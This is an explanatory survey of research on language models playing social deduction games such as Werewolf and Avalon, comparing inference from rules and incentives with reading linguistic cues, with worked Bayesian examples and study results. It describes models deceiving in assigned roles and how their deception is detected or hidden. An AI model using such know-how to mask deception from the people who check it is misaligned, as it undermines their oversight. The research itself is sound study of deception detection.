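# Strategic inference and behavioral cue reading in social deduction games played by language models

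## What are social deduction games, and what are the two skills?

In a social deduction game, some players have hidden roles and the others must identify them from what they say and do. Well-known examples are Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and Among Us. In each, a small group works in secret against a larger group that does not know who they are. Werewolves, Avalon's Evil team and impostors in Among Us are all deceivers, meaning players whose role gives them a reason to hide it.

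The other players can look for a deceiver in two ways. They can reason about the rules and who gains from a vote or a claim, or they can listen for who sounds evasive. The difference matters to researchers who test language models on these games, because a model that works out hidden motives may win only as often as one that has learned a stereotype of how liars talk, even though their abilities differ.

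Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, created Mafia in 1986 or 1987. Andrew Plotkin adapted it into Werewolf in 1997, replacing the mafiosi with werewolves. Avalon, an Arthurian version of the card game The Resistance, came out in 2012. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, notes that computer programs competed at Werewolf in the AIWolf contest, prominent in Japan, long before language models existed. Studies in which language models play these games began to appear in 2023.

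### Werewolf

A moderator, or in experiments a program, secretly gives each player a role. The werewolves learn each other's identities. Everyone else knows only their own role and, usually, the number of wolves. The game then alternates between night and day. At night the wolves agree on a victim, who leaves the game. During the day the survivors hear who died, argue about who is responsible and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win when no wolf is left. In the standard game the wolves win once they equal the villagers in number, because the villagers can no longer outvote them.

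Most versions add special roles on the villagers' side. The seer inspects one player each night and learns whether that player is a wolf. A guard or doctor protects one player from the night's attack. The witch has one dose of antidote and one of poison. A hunter who dies can shoot another player. A seer who announces a finding helps the village but becomes an obvious target for the wolves, and a wolf can also claim to be the seer.

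The roles and rules vary between experiments. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, used seven players: two wolves, two ordinary villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analyzed twelve-player games that included a "wolf king", who can shoot another player on dying. In those games, the wolves could win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, left out the seer, whose nightly checks would have given the villagers a reliable signal. Some experiments also reveal the role of a player who dies, which lets the survivors reconsider earlier votes, while others keep it hidden.

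### Avalon and Among Us

Avalon has five to ten players, who all stay in until the game ends. Two players are Evil in a game of five or six, three in a game of seven to nine, and four in a game of ten. The Evil players normally know one another. Most Good players are Loyal Servants, who know only their own role.

The players attempt up to five quests. For each one, a leader proposes a team of a set size, and everyone votes on it openly and simultaneously. If the team doesn't get a strict majority, the next player becomes leader and proposes again. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a success card or a fail card. Good players must play success, while Evil players may choose either. One fail card usually makes the quest fail, though the fourth quest needs two when seven or more people play. Everyone can see how each player voted and how many fail cards each quest drew, but the cards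 are shuffled to hide who played them.

Evil wins if three quests fail. After three successful quests, Evil can still win if the Assassin, an Evil player, correctly names Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without revealing his role. Some games add Percival, a Good player who sees Merlin and the Evil player Morgana but cannot tell which is which, or Mordred, an Evil player hidden from Merlin.

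According to Dized's *The Resistance*, an online guide to the Avalon rules, players may lie about their role and their beliefs but may never show their card. Evil also wins if players reject five teams in a row. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) changes this last rule by sending the fifth proposed team on the quest without a vote. This makes a run of rejections much less dangerous for Good and changes what a late vote to reject means.

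In the video game Among Us, crew members carry out tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors, who look just like them, kill crew members and sabotage the ship. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win by killing enough of the crew. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) is a text game modeled on Mafia and Among Us. Players search a house for the key that lets them out while one of them is a killer, and anybody in the same room as a murder sees it.

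### How a language model plays

A language model plays entirely through text. In *AvalonBench*, the prompt contains, in order, the rules of the game, the player's role and private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion and a request for an action. The model reasons in writing and then answers, for example by choosing players 1, 3 and 4 for the team. A second model converts the answer into a format the game program can read. During discussion, the program prompts the playing model for a few sentences and adds them to the transcript that the other players receive.

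Experiments differ in how much of the game's history they give the model. Xu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play all seven seats. Its context window was too short for a whole game, so they gave each player the 15 most recent messages, some older ones that disclosed a role, and a reflection that the model wrote by answering questions about the game. Light and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the results of the quests but not the record of who had voted for which team. A model without that record cannot reason from votes, so a poor score is weak evidence about its strategic skill. Mittal's more recent experiments kept the full conversation in the prompt.

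Text also narrows the range of behavioral cues, the surface features of how someone speaks or acts that others take as signs of deceit. Players in a text-only game can't see faces or hear voices, so they have only wording, length and, in some set-ups, eagerness to talk. In Mittal's games, for example, each player bids a whole number from 0 to 10 for the next turn to speak, and the highest bidder speaks.

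Experimenters can also ask a model directly what it believes about other players. In *AvalonBench*, they asked each Loyal Servant for the probability that a given player was Good. This elicited belief can be compared with the player's actual side without waiting to see who wins.

### Strategic inference and cue reading

Strategic inference means judging a player's hidden role from the rules, what each role knows, and what each role gains by a move or statement. Cue reading means judging the role from behavioral cues without considering what the player stands to gain.

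Suppose the players in a game of Werewolf are close to voting out Ben. Anna hesitates, says the group may be rushing things, and votes for someone else. Ben survives by one vote. The next day the group eliminates him, and the moderator reveals that he was a werewolf.

A cue reader suspects Anna as soon as she speaks, because she wavers. Ben's card adds nothing to that suspicion, but it matters a great deal to a player who reasons strategically. A second wolf would have known Ben was a wolf and had a motive to save a partner, whereas a villager who voted as Anna did could only have been in honest doubt. If Ben had been a villager, the same vote would have been little evidence about Anna, or even slight evidence in her favor, since a wolf has no reason to save a villager from elimination. The closeness of the vote also matters, because if Ben had been certain to go, a partner might have done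 better to join the majority and look honest.

This kind of reasoning draws on theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, used the term for the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and purposes to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them lets people predict behavior. To judge Anna's vote, a player has to consider what she knew about Ben and what she wanted.

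Some deductions follow from the rules alone, without any psychology. In a five-player game of Avalon, a Good player without special knowledge knows that two of the other four players are Evil, which makes six possible pairs. If two of those four go on a quest and one fail card turns up, at least one of them must be Evil. That rules out the pair who stayed behind and leaves five possibilities. If these are equally likely, each team member is Evil with probability 3/5 and each of the other two with probability 2/5. A simple bot in *AvalonBench* plays Good by eliminating impossible combinations this way, ignoring votes and talk.

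When the rules leave several possibilities open, players can reason from incentives. A team with a single fail card may still have included more than one Evil player. If two Evil players both play fail, they reveal that both are Evil, so one of them has good reason to play success instead. The benchmark's ordinary Evil bot does this whenever it shares a quest with the Assassin. A Good player who understands this will consider the possibility that everyone on the team was Evil.

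How a player sounds is a different kind of evidence, because it is unrelated to the game's rules. Cui and colleagues counted words in categories such as certainty, hedging and emotional intensification in 5,404 public statements by 12 models, and the same categories could be counted in a job interview.

Computer models of these games do not always separate the three kinds of evidence. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) divides evidence into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the number of fail cards, rule out some assignments of roles to players. Soft constraints, such as claims, votes and voiced suspicions, make the remaining assignments more or less probable. Neither category includes tone. This division works well for a program that has to compute probabilities, but it groups a vote that would benefit only a wolf with a passing remark that someone looks suspicious.

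Both skills can draw on either moves or talk. If two players claim to be the seer in a game that has only one, a player can infer from their statements and the rules that at least one of them is lying. A move can also serve as a behavioral cue. A model that has seen many game transcripts might learn that players who vote to save a wolf often turn out to be wolves, and apply that pattern without considering what Anna knew or wanted. In this example, it would reach the same verdict as a player who had reasoned about those things.

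Researchers who study animals face a similar difficulty. *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) points out that a chimpanzee could group pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display, learn that a charge tends to follow, and adjust its behavior without attributing anger or intent to the other animal. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind in both chimpanzees and Werewolf players.

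Even wording can be hard to classify. In one game that Cui and colleagues analyzed, a wolf objected that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence". The study's emotion dictionary counted the Chinese word for "too" as emotional intensification, although the wolf was questioning whether the two claims were plausible.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule puts all these kinds of evidence on a common scale. In the odds form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

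posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the player is a deceiver, divided by its probability if the player is not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds that the player is a deceiver. Something the rules make impossible for a deceiver has a ratio of 0 and clears the player.

In a seven-player game with two wolves, a villager knows that two of the other six players are wolves, so each has a 1/3 chance of being one, or odds of 1 to 2. If 60% of wolves and 50% of village-side players hesitate when they speak, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Hesitation then raises a player's odds of being a wolf to 1.2 to 2, a probability of 37.5%. If wolves are four times as likely as village-side players to cast a particular vote, that vote alone raises the original odds to 4 to 2, or 67%. These rates are invented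 to illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the villager observes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the player is a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 33% |
| The player hesitates | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| The player does not hesitate | 0.8 | 29% |
| A vote four times likelier from a wolf | 4 | 67% |
| Hesitation and the vote, if independent | 4.8 | 71% |

So even a cue that wolves show more often than other players can be nearly useless for deciding whom to eliminate. It would take eight independent cues of this strength to outweigh the one vote, and independent cues are hard to find. If Anna hesitated because she was about to cast an awkward vote, the hesitation and the vote are largely the same piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios counts it twice.

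The two kinds of evidence also differ in how easily a deceiver can tamper with them. A wolf who learns that hesitation arouses suspicion can stop hesitating and loses little or nothing by doing so. The cue's likelihood ratio then falls toward 1. Players can also fake a cue. Mittal added a Jester to Werewolf, a role that wins only if the others vote it out, so a Jester benefits from looking guilty.

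Payoffs are harder to escape because the rules fix them. Losing a partner hurts the wolves however smoothly they talk. A wolf can still vote against a partner to win the village's trust, but if that vote is decisive, the wolves lose a member. However, strategic inference works only on opponents who pursue their payoffs with some competence. The GPT-3.5 players in *AvalonBench* often announced in open discussion that they were Evil, despite instructions not to, so catching them required neither strategic inference nor behavioral cue reading.

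## How much can be worked out from moves and incentives alone?

In Avalon, two failed quests can be enough to prove that a player is Good. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of whom are Evil. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, Carol and Dave go on the second, and both quests fail. Each pair must include one of the two Evil players, so Eve, who went on neither quest, is Good.

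### A worked example

Two Evil players among five make ten possible pairs. Each failure means that at least one member of the party was Evil.

| Possible Evil pairs | What the quests show |
|---|---|
| Carol and Dave, Carol and Eve, Dave and Eve | The first failure rules these out |
| Alice and Bob, Alice and Eve, Bob and Eve | The second failure rules these out |
| Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, Bob and Dave | Still possible |

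Eve appears in none of the four remaining pairs, so she must be Good. Each of the others appears in two of the four, so each has a 50% chance of being Evil. In the original puzzle, an Evil player on a quest sabotages it 70% of the time. This doesn't change the probabilities, because every remaining pair puts exactly one Evil player on each quest and so had the same chance, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, of producing two failures.

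The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model that writes out long chains of reasoning, failed to work out that Eve was Good at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Rahimirad and colleagues print one wrong answer, which gives every player 50% on the grounds that each appears in half of the possible pairs. Larger models solved the puzzle.

An onlooker would calculate these percentages, and so would Eve. A member of a failed party can infer more. If Alice is Good, she knows that Bob sabotaged the first quest, and she only has to decide between Carol and Dave.

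The votes can take an onlooker further. Suppose that Alice had approved the second party and Bob had rejected it. In all four remaining pairs, either Alice or Bob is Evil and has a partner in that party. An Evil player has a reason to approve a party that contains a partner, because the partner can sabotage the quest. Say that Evil players approve such parties 80% of the time, while Good players, who don't know who is who, approve any party 50% of the time. The two votes then have these probabilities:

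- if Alice is Evil and Bob is Good: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- if Bob is Evil and Alice is Good: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The odds are 4 to 1 that Alice rather than Bob is Evil, so her probability of being Evil rises to 80% and his falls to 20%. Carol and Dave stay at 50% because these two votes are equally likely whether Carol or Dave is Evil.

With these numbers, the probability that Alice is Evil equals the assumed rate at which Evil players approve a partner's party. If Evil players expect others to study their votes and approve only 50% of the time, as Good players do, the probability returns to 50% and her approval is no longer evidence either way. If they overcorrect to 20%, her approval suggests that she is Good. An opponent who still assumes 80% after Evil players have switched to 50% will accuse Alice confidently and be wrong half the time.

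Ruling out possible Evil pairs requires only the rules, but interpreting a vote requires a model of the opponent's strategy. As in Werewolf, hiding has a drawback, because an Evil player who rejects a partner's party to avoid suspicion may lose a chance to sabotage a quest.

### When deceivers imitate perfectly

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) worked out how much the honest players could still achieve if the deceivers imitated them perfectly. Their version of the game has no special roles, and the honest players learn the role of everyone they vote out.

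In Mafia, the citizens provably can do no better than eliminate people at random. Whatever strategy they adopt, the mafiosi can follow it exactly as honest citizens would until the mafiosi are in the majority. Until then, their behavior doesn't distinguish them from citizens, so the vote eliminates them only in proportion to their numbers. To choose at random, all residents announce a number at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of residents determines who is eliminated. The result is random if even one resident honestly picks a random number. The announcements have to be simultaneous because a mafioso who spoke last could choose a number that made the sum select a citizen.

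Under this strategy, the mafia and the citizens have comparable chances of winning when the mafia has on the order of √R members in a town of R residents. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the chances were even at about 0.643√R, or some 64 mafiosi in a town of 10,000. The mafia can be this small because every night's victim is a citizen, and the day's vote usually eliminates a citizen too. By the time the town has shrunk to a hundredth of its size, the mafia has shrunk on average only to about a tenth, so 64 mafiosi among 10,000 residents become roughly 6 among 100. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) found that Braverman and colleagues' main theorem does not hold exactly as stated, but confirmed its conclusion with nearly tight bounds on the winning probability.

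The same calculation can be done by hand for a standard game of Werewolf of ordinary size, with seven players, two wolves and no special roles, starting with a day vote. The first random vote hits a wolf with probability 2/7, after which the village wins 7 times in 15. If the vote misses, the village wins 2 times in 15. Overall, the village wins 8 games in 35, or 23%.

With a single detective, Mafia's equivalent of the seer, in the game, the mafia needs to be a fixed share of the town to have a reasonable chance, however large the town is. Surprisingly, the detective's most useful discoveries are citizens. A detective is unlikely to live long enough to find every mafioso, but can secretly send each confirmed citizen a list of the others and then ask the town to eliminate the detective. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine, and the citizens on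 it can then vote as a bloc.

*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) describes another problem with voting at random without such a protocol. In the television game *The Traitors*, the Traitors can coordinate their votes and hide them among everyone else's random ones. The paper proposes that all players agree on a fixed pattern, such as voting for the person on their left. Everyone then receives one vote, and a Traitor who breaks the pattern stands out.

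Avalon offers the honest side more evidence, since Evil has to sabotage quests to win. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes how often Good wins when both sides play optimally. It assumes that players can exchange private messages and that Evil knows Good's strategy and responds to it as well as possible. Without special roles, Good wins 3/10 of five-player games and 1/3 of six-player games.

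The five-player figure follows from the same ten pairs as in the example. Each Evil pair leaves a different trio of Good players, so there are ten possible trios. Three of the five quests need three players. Evil does no worse by letting both two-player quests succeed, so Good needs one more success. To get it, Good must send the right trio, and it has three guesses among the ten.

Carminati and colleagues also showed that, in optimal play, Good can choose the parties in advance and ignore everything that happens during proposals and votes. This extends the 50% case from the example to the whole game, so Alice's vote is no help to Good against perfect opponents. Merlin's private knowledge helps much more. Adding him raises Good's chance of winning a five-player game from 3/10 to 2/3, even though Evil can now win by identifying him.

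Good can guarantee these figures against the best possible opponents. Real deceivers, whether people or programs, reveal information through their votes, so a player who knows how they tend to vote can do better.

### Where the model of the opponent comes from

A program that infers roles from moves needs something to replace the 80% in the example. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program for five-player Avalon that calculates a replacement from the payoffs. It uses counterfactual regret minimization, a method that plays through the game repeatedly and makes each role more likely to choose moves that would have led to higher payoffs. Searching every line of play to the end would take too long, so neural networks estimate the winning chances at intermediate points.

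DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles, which include Merlin and the Assassin. It updates them by a version of Bayes' rule:

belief in an assignment ∝ prior × consistency × likelihood

The prior is the same for all 60 assignments. Consistency is 0 for assignments that contradict the record and 1 for the rest, and this step eliminated the six pairs. The likelihood is the probability that players with those roles would have made the recorded moves, and it corresponds to the 0.40 and 0.10 for the votes. DeepRole derives the likelihood from the strategy it has calculated for each role, so the inference directly accounts for what each player stands to gain. This brings it closer to strategic inference than programs that only learn which moves tend to go with which roles, but it assumes that others play roughly as it would.

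Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website where people play Avalon. The human players could chat freely, but DeepRole neither wrote nor processed messages. The table gives the win rate of the team that a fifth player joined.

| Other four players | Side of the fifth player | Fifth player is DeepRole | Fifth player is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | Good | 34.4% | 25.6% |
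| DeepRole | Evil | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Human | Good | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Human | Evil | 67.4% | 59.7% |

DeepRole did better than the average human in every row. The figures for DeepRole among four humans are uncertain because they come from only 37 games as Good and 43 as Evil, and the humans knew which player was the program. With four DeepRole players, the samples are much larger and the advantage is clear. But a win rate also reflects how well a player proposes teams, hides as Evil and picks out Merlin.

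DeepRole's beliefs are more direct evidence of detection. Serrino and colleagues gave it the moves from games between humans, which it had never trained on, and the probability it assigned to the true Evil pair rose as the games went on. People's moves therefore reveal something about their roles even to an observer who ignores everything they say.

CSP4SDG takes a simpler approach, in which a language model turns the record of a game into constraints and a solver then scores every assignment of roles that the hard constraints allow. A claim such as "I am Percival" multiplies the score of each assignment that fits it by a large factor (10,000 in the experiments). Votes and weak suspicions add small amounts, and those that narrow the possibilities more get larger weights.

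Xu and colleagues treat a vote as the voter's opinion about the team. Alice's approval of the second party would count slightly in favor of Carol and Dave, but not against Alice. The solver does not model an Evil player's incentive to approve a partner's party. It combines the rules with the record thoroughly, but takes the players' stated opinions largely at face value and gives a false claim as much weight as a true one.

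Even so, it was much better than guessing. The next table shows results for six-player Avalon from the viewpoint of a Loyal Servant. The score is the average probability assigned to each player's exact role, not just their side. The two columns come from different collections with rounds sampled differently, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Games with chat | Games without chat |
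|---|---|---|
| Guessing, own role known | 0.33 | – |
| Hard constraints only | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Hard and soft constraints | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Language model alone | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Language model given the solver's results | 0.12 | 0.39 |

In the games with chat, hard constraints account for most of the improvement over guessing. Claims, votes and suspicions together add only 0.04.

GPT-4o-mini's low score of 0.13 is poor evidence about reasoning. A Servant who was certain of their own role and wrong about everyone else's would score higher, at 0.17. The model did no better when the prompt included the solver's answers, which it could have copied for a score of about 0.60. Long transcripts seem to have disrupted even its ability to fill in a table of probabilities. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 0.15 and 0.17 without the solver. All of these models date from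 2024 or the first half of 2025, and none was built to reason at length before answering.

The games without chat allow a fairer comparison. In those games, the model reproduced the solver's results when given them, but scored only 0.29 on its own, compared with 0.39 for the hard constraints. It could handle the format but did not work out what followed from the quests.

Xu and colleagues also analyzed 44 games of Mafia without special roles, in which a night kill reveals only that the victim was a bystander. An outside observer scored 0.68 by guessing, 0.70 by applying hard constraints, and 0.73 by also using votes and accusations. One would expect this from Braverman and colleagues' argument, because the rules leave little to deduce without quests or a detective.

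### What GRAIL learns from past games

Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, a system that learns from past games how players in each role tend to act. It plays only as Good, in a six-player version of Avalon with two Evil players and no special roles. Its main component is a factor graph, a network of variables linked by functions that score how well their values fit together. Each player has a variable for whether they are Evil, and other variables represent the parties, votes and quest results.

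One function enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. For each player, another function uses a small neural network to estimate the probability that the player is Evil, given the parties, votes and results so far. Rahimirad and colleagues trained the network on more than 100,000 recorded games without their chat, although tests showed that between 2,500 and 5,000 would have been enough. A search over the graph then combines the probabilities to find the most plausible overall assignment of roles.

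For each player, a language model reads the chat and GRAIL's current belief about that player, then answers whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts the answer into a prior slightly above or below 50%, with a larger shift later in the game. GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages to the other players.

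The number of Evil players is the only rule built into the graph. The network has to learn everything else from examples, even that a failed quest had an Evil member. Nothing in its design represents what a player knew or wanted. If GRAIL identifies deceivers, this shows that moves contain evidence about roles, but not that any part of the system reasoned about motives. If Evil players changed their habits, as in the switch from 80% to 50%, the network would not adjust until someone retrained it.

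Rahimirad and colleagues first matched teams of four identical Good players against two identical Evil players, with 20 games per pairing. GRAIL used GPT-4.1 as its language model, as did ReCon, an earlier system that prompts a model to reason through the situation in several steps. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini are reasoning models from the first half of 2025, and in these games each model chose the moves and also wrote the messages. The table gives the share of games that Good won.

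| Good team | vs. random Evil | vs. ReCon | vs. DeepSeek-R1 | vs. o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 57, so there is no real difference between them. GRAIL's lead over ReCon and o4-mini is much larger. The full-size model evidently got about as much out of the game as GRAIL through written reasoning alone, but it generated more than ten times as much text per round.

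Against a perfect Evil team, Good can expect to win only one in three six-player games without special roles. In the table, GRAIL, playing as Good, won 18 of 20 games against o4-mini and 14 of 20 against DeepSeek-R1, so these models were far from perfect play and revealed their roles through their moves, their talk or both. ReCon held GRAIL to 9 wins in 20, and 20 games are too few to distinguish that rate from one in three.

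### What language adds to the moves

To separate the contributions of moves and talk, Rahimirad and colleagues ran GRAIL without one or the other. They played 40 games for each version, using Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Full GRAIL did best at every size. The version without the language prior still won 75% of its games with the smallest model, while the version that relied on the language model's judgment alone did much worse as the model shrank.

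The language model's answers also improve with model size. Rahimirad and colleagues counted each answer of "higher" as an accusation and computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of Evil players who were accused. The score was 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.60 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.73 for the largest. When they gave the smallest model's answers more influence, the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs fell from 0.89 to 0.76. With the largest model, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 however much influence its answers had.

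Avalon players spend much of their time arguing about votes and failed quests, so a model that reads the chat can reason from incentives as well as from behavioral cues. Comparing moves with talk in this experiment therefore doesn't separate strategic inference from cue reading. The language model also saw GRAIL's current belief about the player before answering. The experiment shows how much a source of information contributed, but not how the model used it.

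Larger language models did not always play better unaided. When Llama 3.1 made all the decisions, the 405-billion-parameter version won fewer games than the 70-billion one. Rahimirad and colleagues traced this to the larger model's tendency to agree when an Evil player asked to join the party. GRAIL's voting rule protected against this, because persuasion could affect its decision only by shifting a probability.

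In the final test, a study with 44 participants, two humans played Evil against a Good team of one human and three copies of an AI agent. The participants did not know that any of the players were programs. The Good team won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. The difference is large, but with so few games it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

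The votes provide more data, since every player votes on each proposed party. Approving a party amounts to predicting that it contains no Evil player. By this measure, GRAIL judged parties better than o4-mini (p = 0.010) and the human players (p = 0.007), who were novices. Participants also rated GRAIL's suggestions as more helpful than those of human teammates.

GRAIL's estimates were less confident against people, however. In five-round games between agents, its final estimates of who was Good and who was Evil formed sharp, high-confidence peaks. In games with humans, the estimates still separated the two groups, but with more overlap. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that the humans were better at deception than the language models.

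The language prior also made more difference in these games with humans than in games between agents. The researchers take this as a sign that linguistic and behavioral cues matter more with humans. It might equally mean that people revealed less through their votes and quests, which left more uncertainty for the chat to resolve, or that they argued about the moves in more informative ways. The comparison rests on the distributions of GRAIL's beliefs with and without the prior. Nobody tested GRAIL without language against people, so it is unknown how many of its ten wins depended on the chat.

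## What gives deceivers away in how they speak?

Liars and truth tellers behave differently in many small ways, but few of the differences are large enough to be useful. Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues in *Cues to deception* (2003). On average, liars were tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling, with fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual details. Many other behaviors had only a weak link to lying or no discernible link. The cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money.

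The true differences may be smaller still. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many published figures. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people are poor at catching lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because valid cues are lacking.

Studies of social deduction games mostly measure how deceivers talk, which is not quite the same as measuring how lies sound, because the game record shows only who had a deceptive role. A werewolf can say many true things, and a villager can sincerely say something false. In a laboratory study, the experimenter usually knows which statements are lies.

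### Forum games between people

*The Mafiascum Dataset* (De Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) contains 685 games of Mafia from an internet forum where each game day usually lasts two weeks. Each document in the dataset contains everything one player wrote in one game. The 9,676 documents average 3,940 words, and Mafia players wrote about 23% of them. Because the game assigns roles at random, the comparison between Mafia players and other players isn't distorted by the kind of person who chooses to deceive.

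The researchers tested 18 features adapted from cues that a 2015 meta-analysis of 44 studies had linked to deception. Only six differed significantly between Mafia players and townsfolk, and four of those six differed in the opposite direction from the earlier research. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen Mafia player scores higher on that feature than a randomly chosen townsperson, which would be 50% for a useless feature.

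| Feature | Deceivers in earlier studies | Mafia players on the forum | Probability that the Mafia player scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Shorter | Shorter | 45% |
| Third-person pronouns | More | More | 53% |
| Second-person pronouns | More | Fewer | 48% |
| The word "but" | Fewer (as part of a wider group) | More | 54% |
| Sensory words | Fewer | More | 52% |
| Quantifiers | Fewer | More | 53% |

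De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that the Mafia players were trying to persuade others rather than make conversation, which would explain why they wrote "but" more often and "you" less often. They had no explanation for the sensory words.

Mafia players also wrote longer posts but posted less often, so their total output was about the same as everyone else's. They may have waited to hear an honest opinion before giving their own, while townsfolk could post thoughts as they occurred to them. In earlier studies, deceivers wrote more than truth tellers in an experiment conducted by email, but less in Chinese chat-room games of Mafia in which players had three minutes to agree on an elimination. The amount someone writes is therefore not a consistent sign of deception, even among human Mafia players.

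Combining the features with a numerical summary of each player's vocabulary raised the program's probability of ranking a Mafia player above a townsperson to 59%. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff midway between them would flag about 57% of Mafia players and 43% of townsfolk. Being flagged would then raise a player's probability of being Mafia from 23% to 28% (a likelihood ratio of 1.3). The ranking probability was 68% for documents of 5,000 to 9,000 words and 59% to 62% for longer ones.

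Some cues may also depend on the speaker's inexperience. One forum member found that new players who greeted everyone at the start of a game were more likely to be Mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis failed to replicate this in their own collection, which came mostly from experienced players. Votes can also be uninformative. Another member found that, in games for new players, Mafia members were as likely as townsfolk to join a vote that eliminated a Mafia member.

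Special roles create a further difficulty on another site, Epicmafia. Players who have these roles often do best to announce them immediately, and in most games a Mafia member who falsely claims one will be contradicted by the real holder. A program could therefore learn to identify townsfolk by their uncontested claims without learning how deceivers sound. In *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero avoided the complicated rules of online communities by studying human players in a controlled version of Mafia. They recruited 460 English-speaking participants and recorded 44 games.

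### Wolves and villagers played by language models

Special roles cause the same problem when the speakers are language models. A seer has inspections to report and an ordinary villager has none, so their speeches differ even though both are honest. Cui and colleagues found this difference in 150 twelve-player games of Chinese Werewolf, from which they took 5,404 statements. A simple text classifier distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy. It distinguished the village's own special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, although neither of those groups was hiding that it was on the wolf team.

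Their main analysis therefore compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They also left out the wolf king because it often imitates special roles. The two groups still differ, since ordinary wolves can pretend to be the seer, know their partners, and want a different outcome.

The 12 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Cui and colleagues used two of the newer models already available, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in a separate test. They counted words from 12 categories and adjusted for the speaking model and statement length. The table shows six of the categories. Its last column, calculated from the unadjusted effect sizes, uses the same scale as the Mafia forum figures.

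| Category | Adjusted difference, wolves minus villagers (hits per 100 words) | Probability that a random wolf statement scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| References to others | +0.147 | 55% |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 | 57% |
| Certainty | +0.074 | 52% |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 | 51% |
| Hedging | +0.059 | 51% |
| Aggression | −0.122 | 44% |

Most of these cues are as faint as those of human Mafia players. The wolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. Both are possible because the figures are averages over many statements, and a wolf might accuse an innocent player firmly and then turn vague when someone asks about a partner. Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation or settle on another.

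Survival might also contribute, because wolves who survived the first round had used more words of certainty than those eliminated early, and only survivors speak in later rounds. Counting confident words also doesn't measure whether the speaker had grounds for confidence. Three human annotators rated 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles and found no clear difference between wolves and villagers in how often they made confident claims with little basis.

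The largest word effect, emotional intensification, depends almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference falls from 0.139 to 0.002. Removing any one of the other 12 words in the category leaves the difference between 0.134 and 0.146. *Tai* need not express emotion, as when the wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". The category's count correlated only weakly (0.16) with the annotators' ratings of emotion.

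On scales from 0 to 3, after adjustment for model and length, the annotators rated the wolves 0.42 points higher for excessive defensive explanation, 0.32 for presenting themselves as trustworthy, 0.26 for talking about themselves and 0.19 for emotional emphasis. The dictionary's category for defensiveness had shown no difference. People reading whole statements evidently noticed something that the word lists did not capture, though Cui and colleagues had chosen most of these scales because the roles had differed on them in earlier ratings by language models.

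### Guessing the role from one statement

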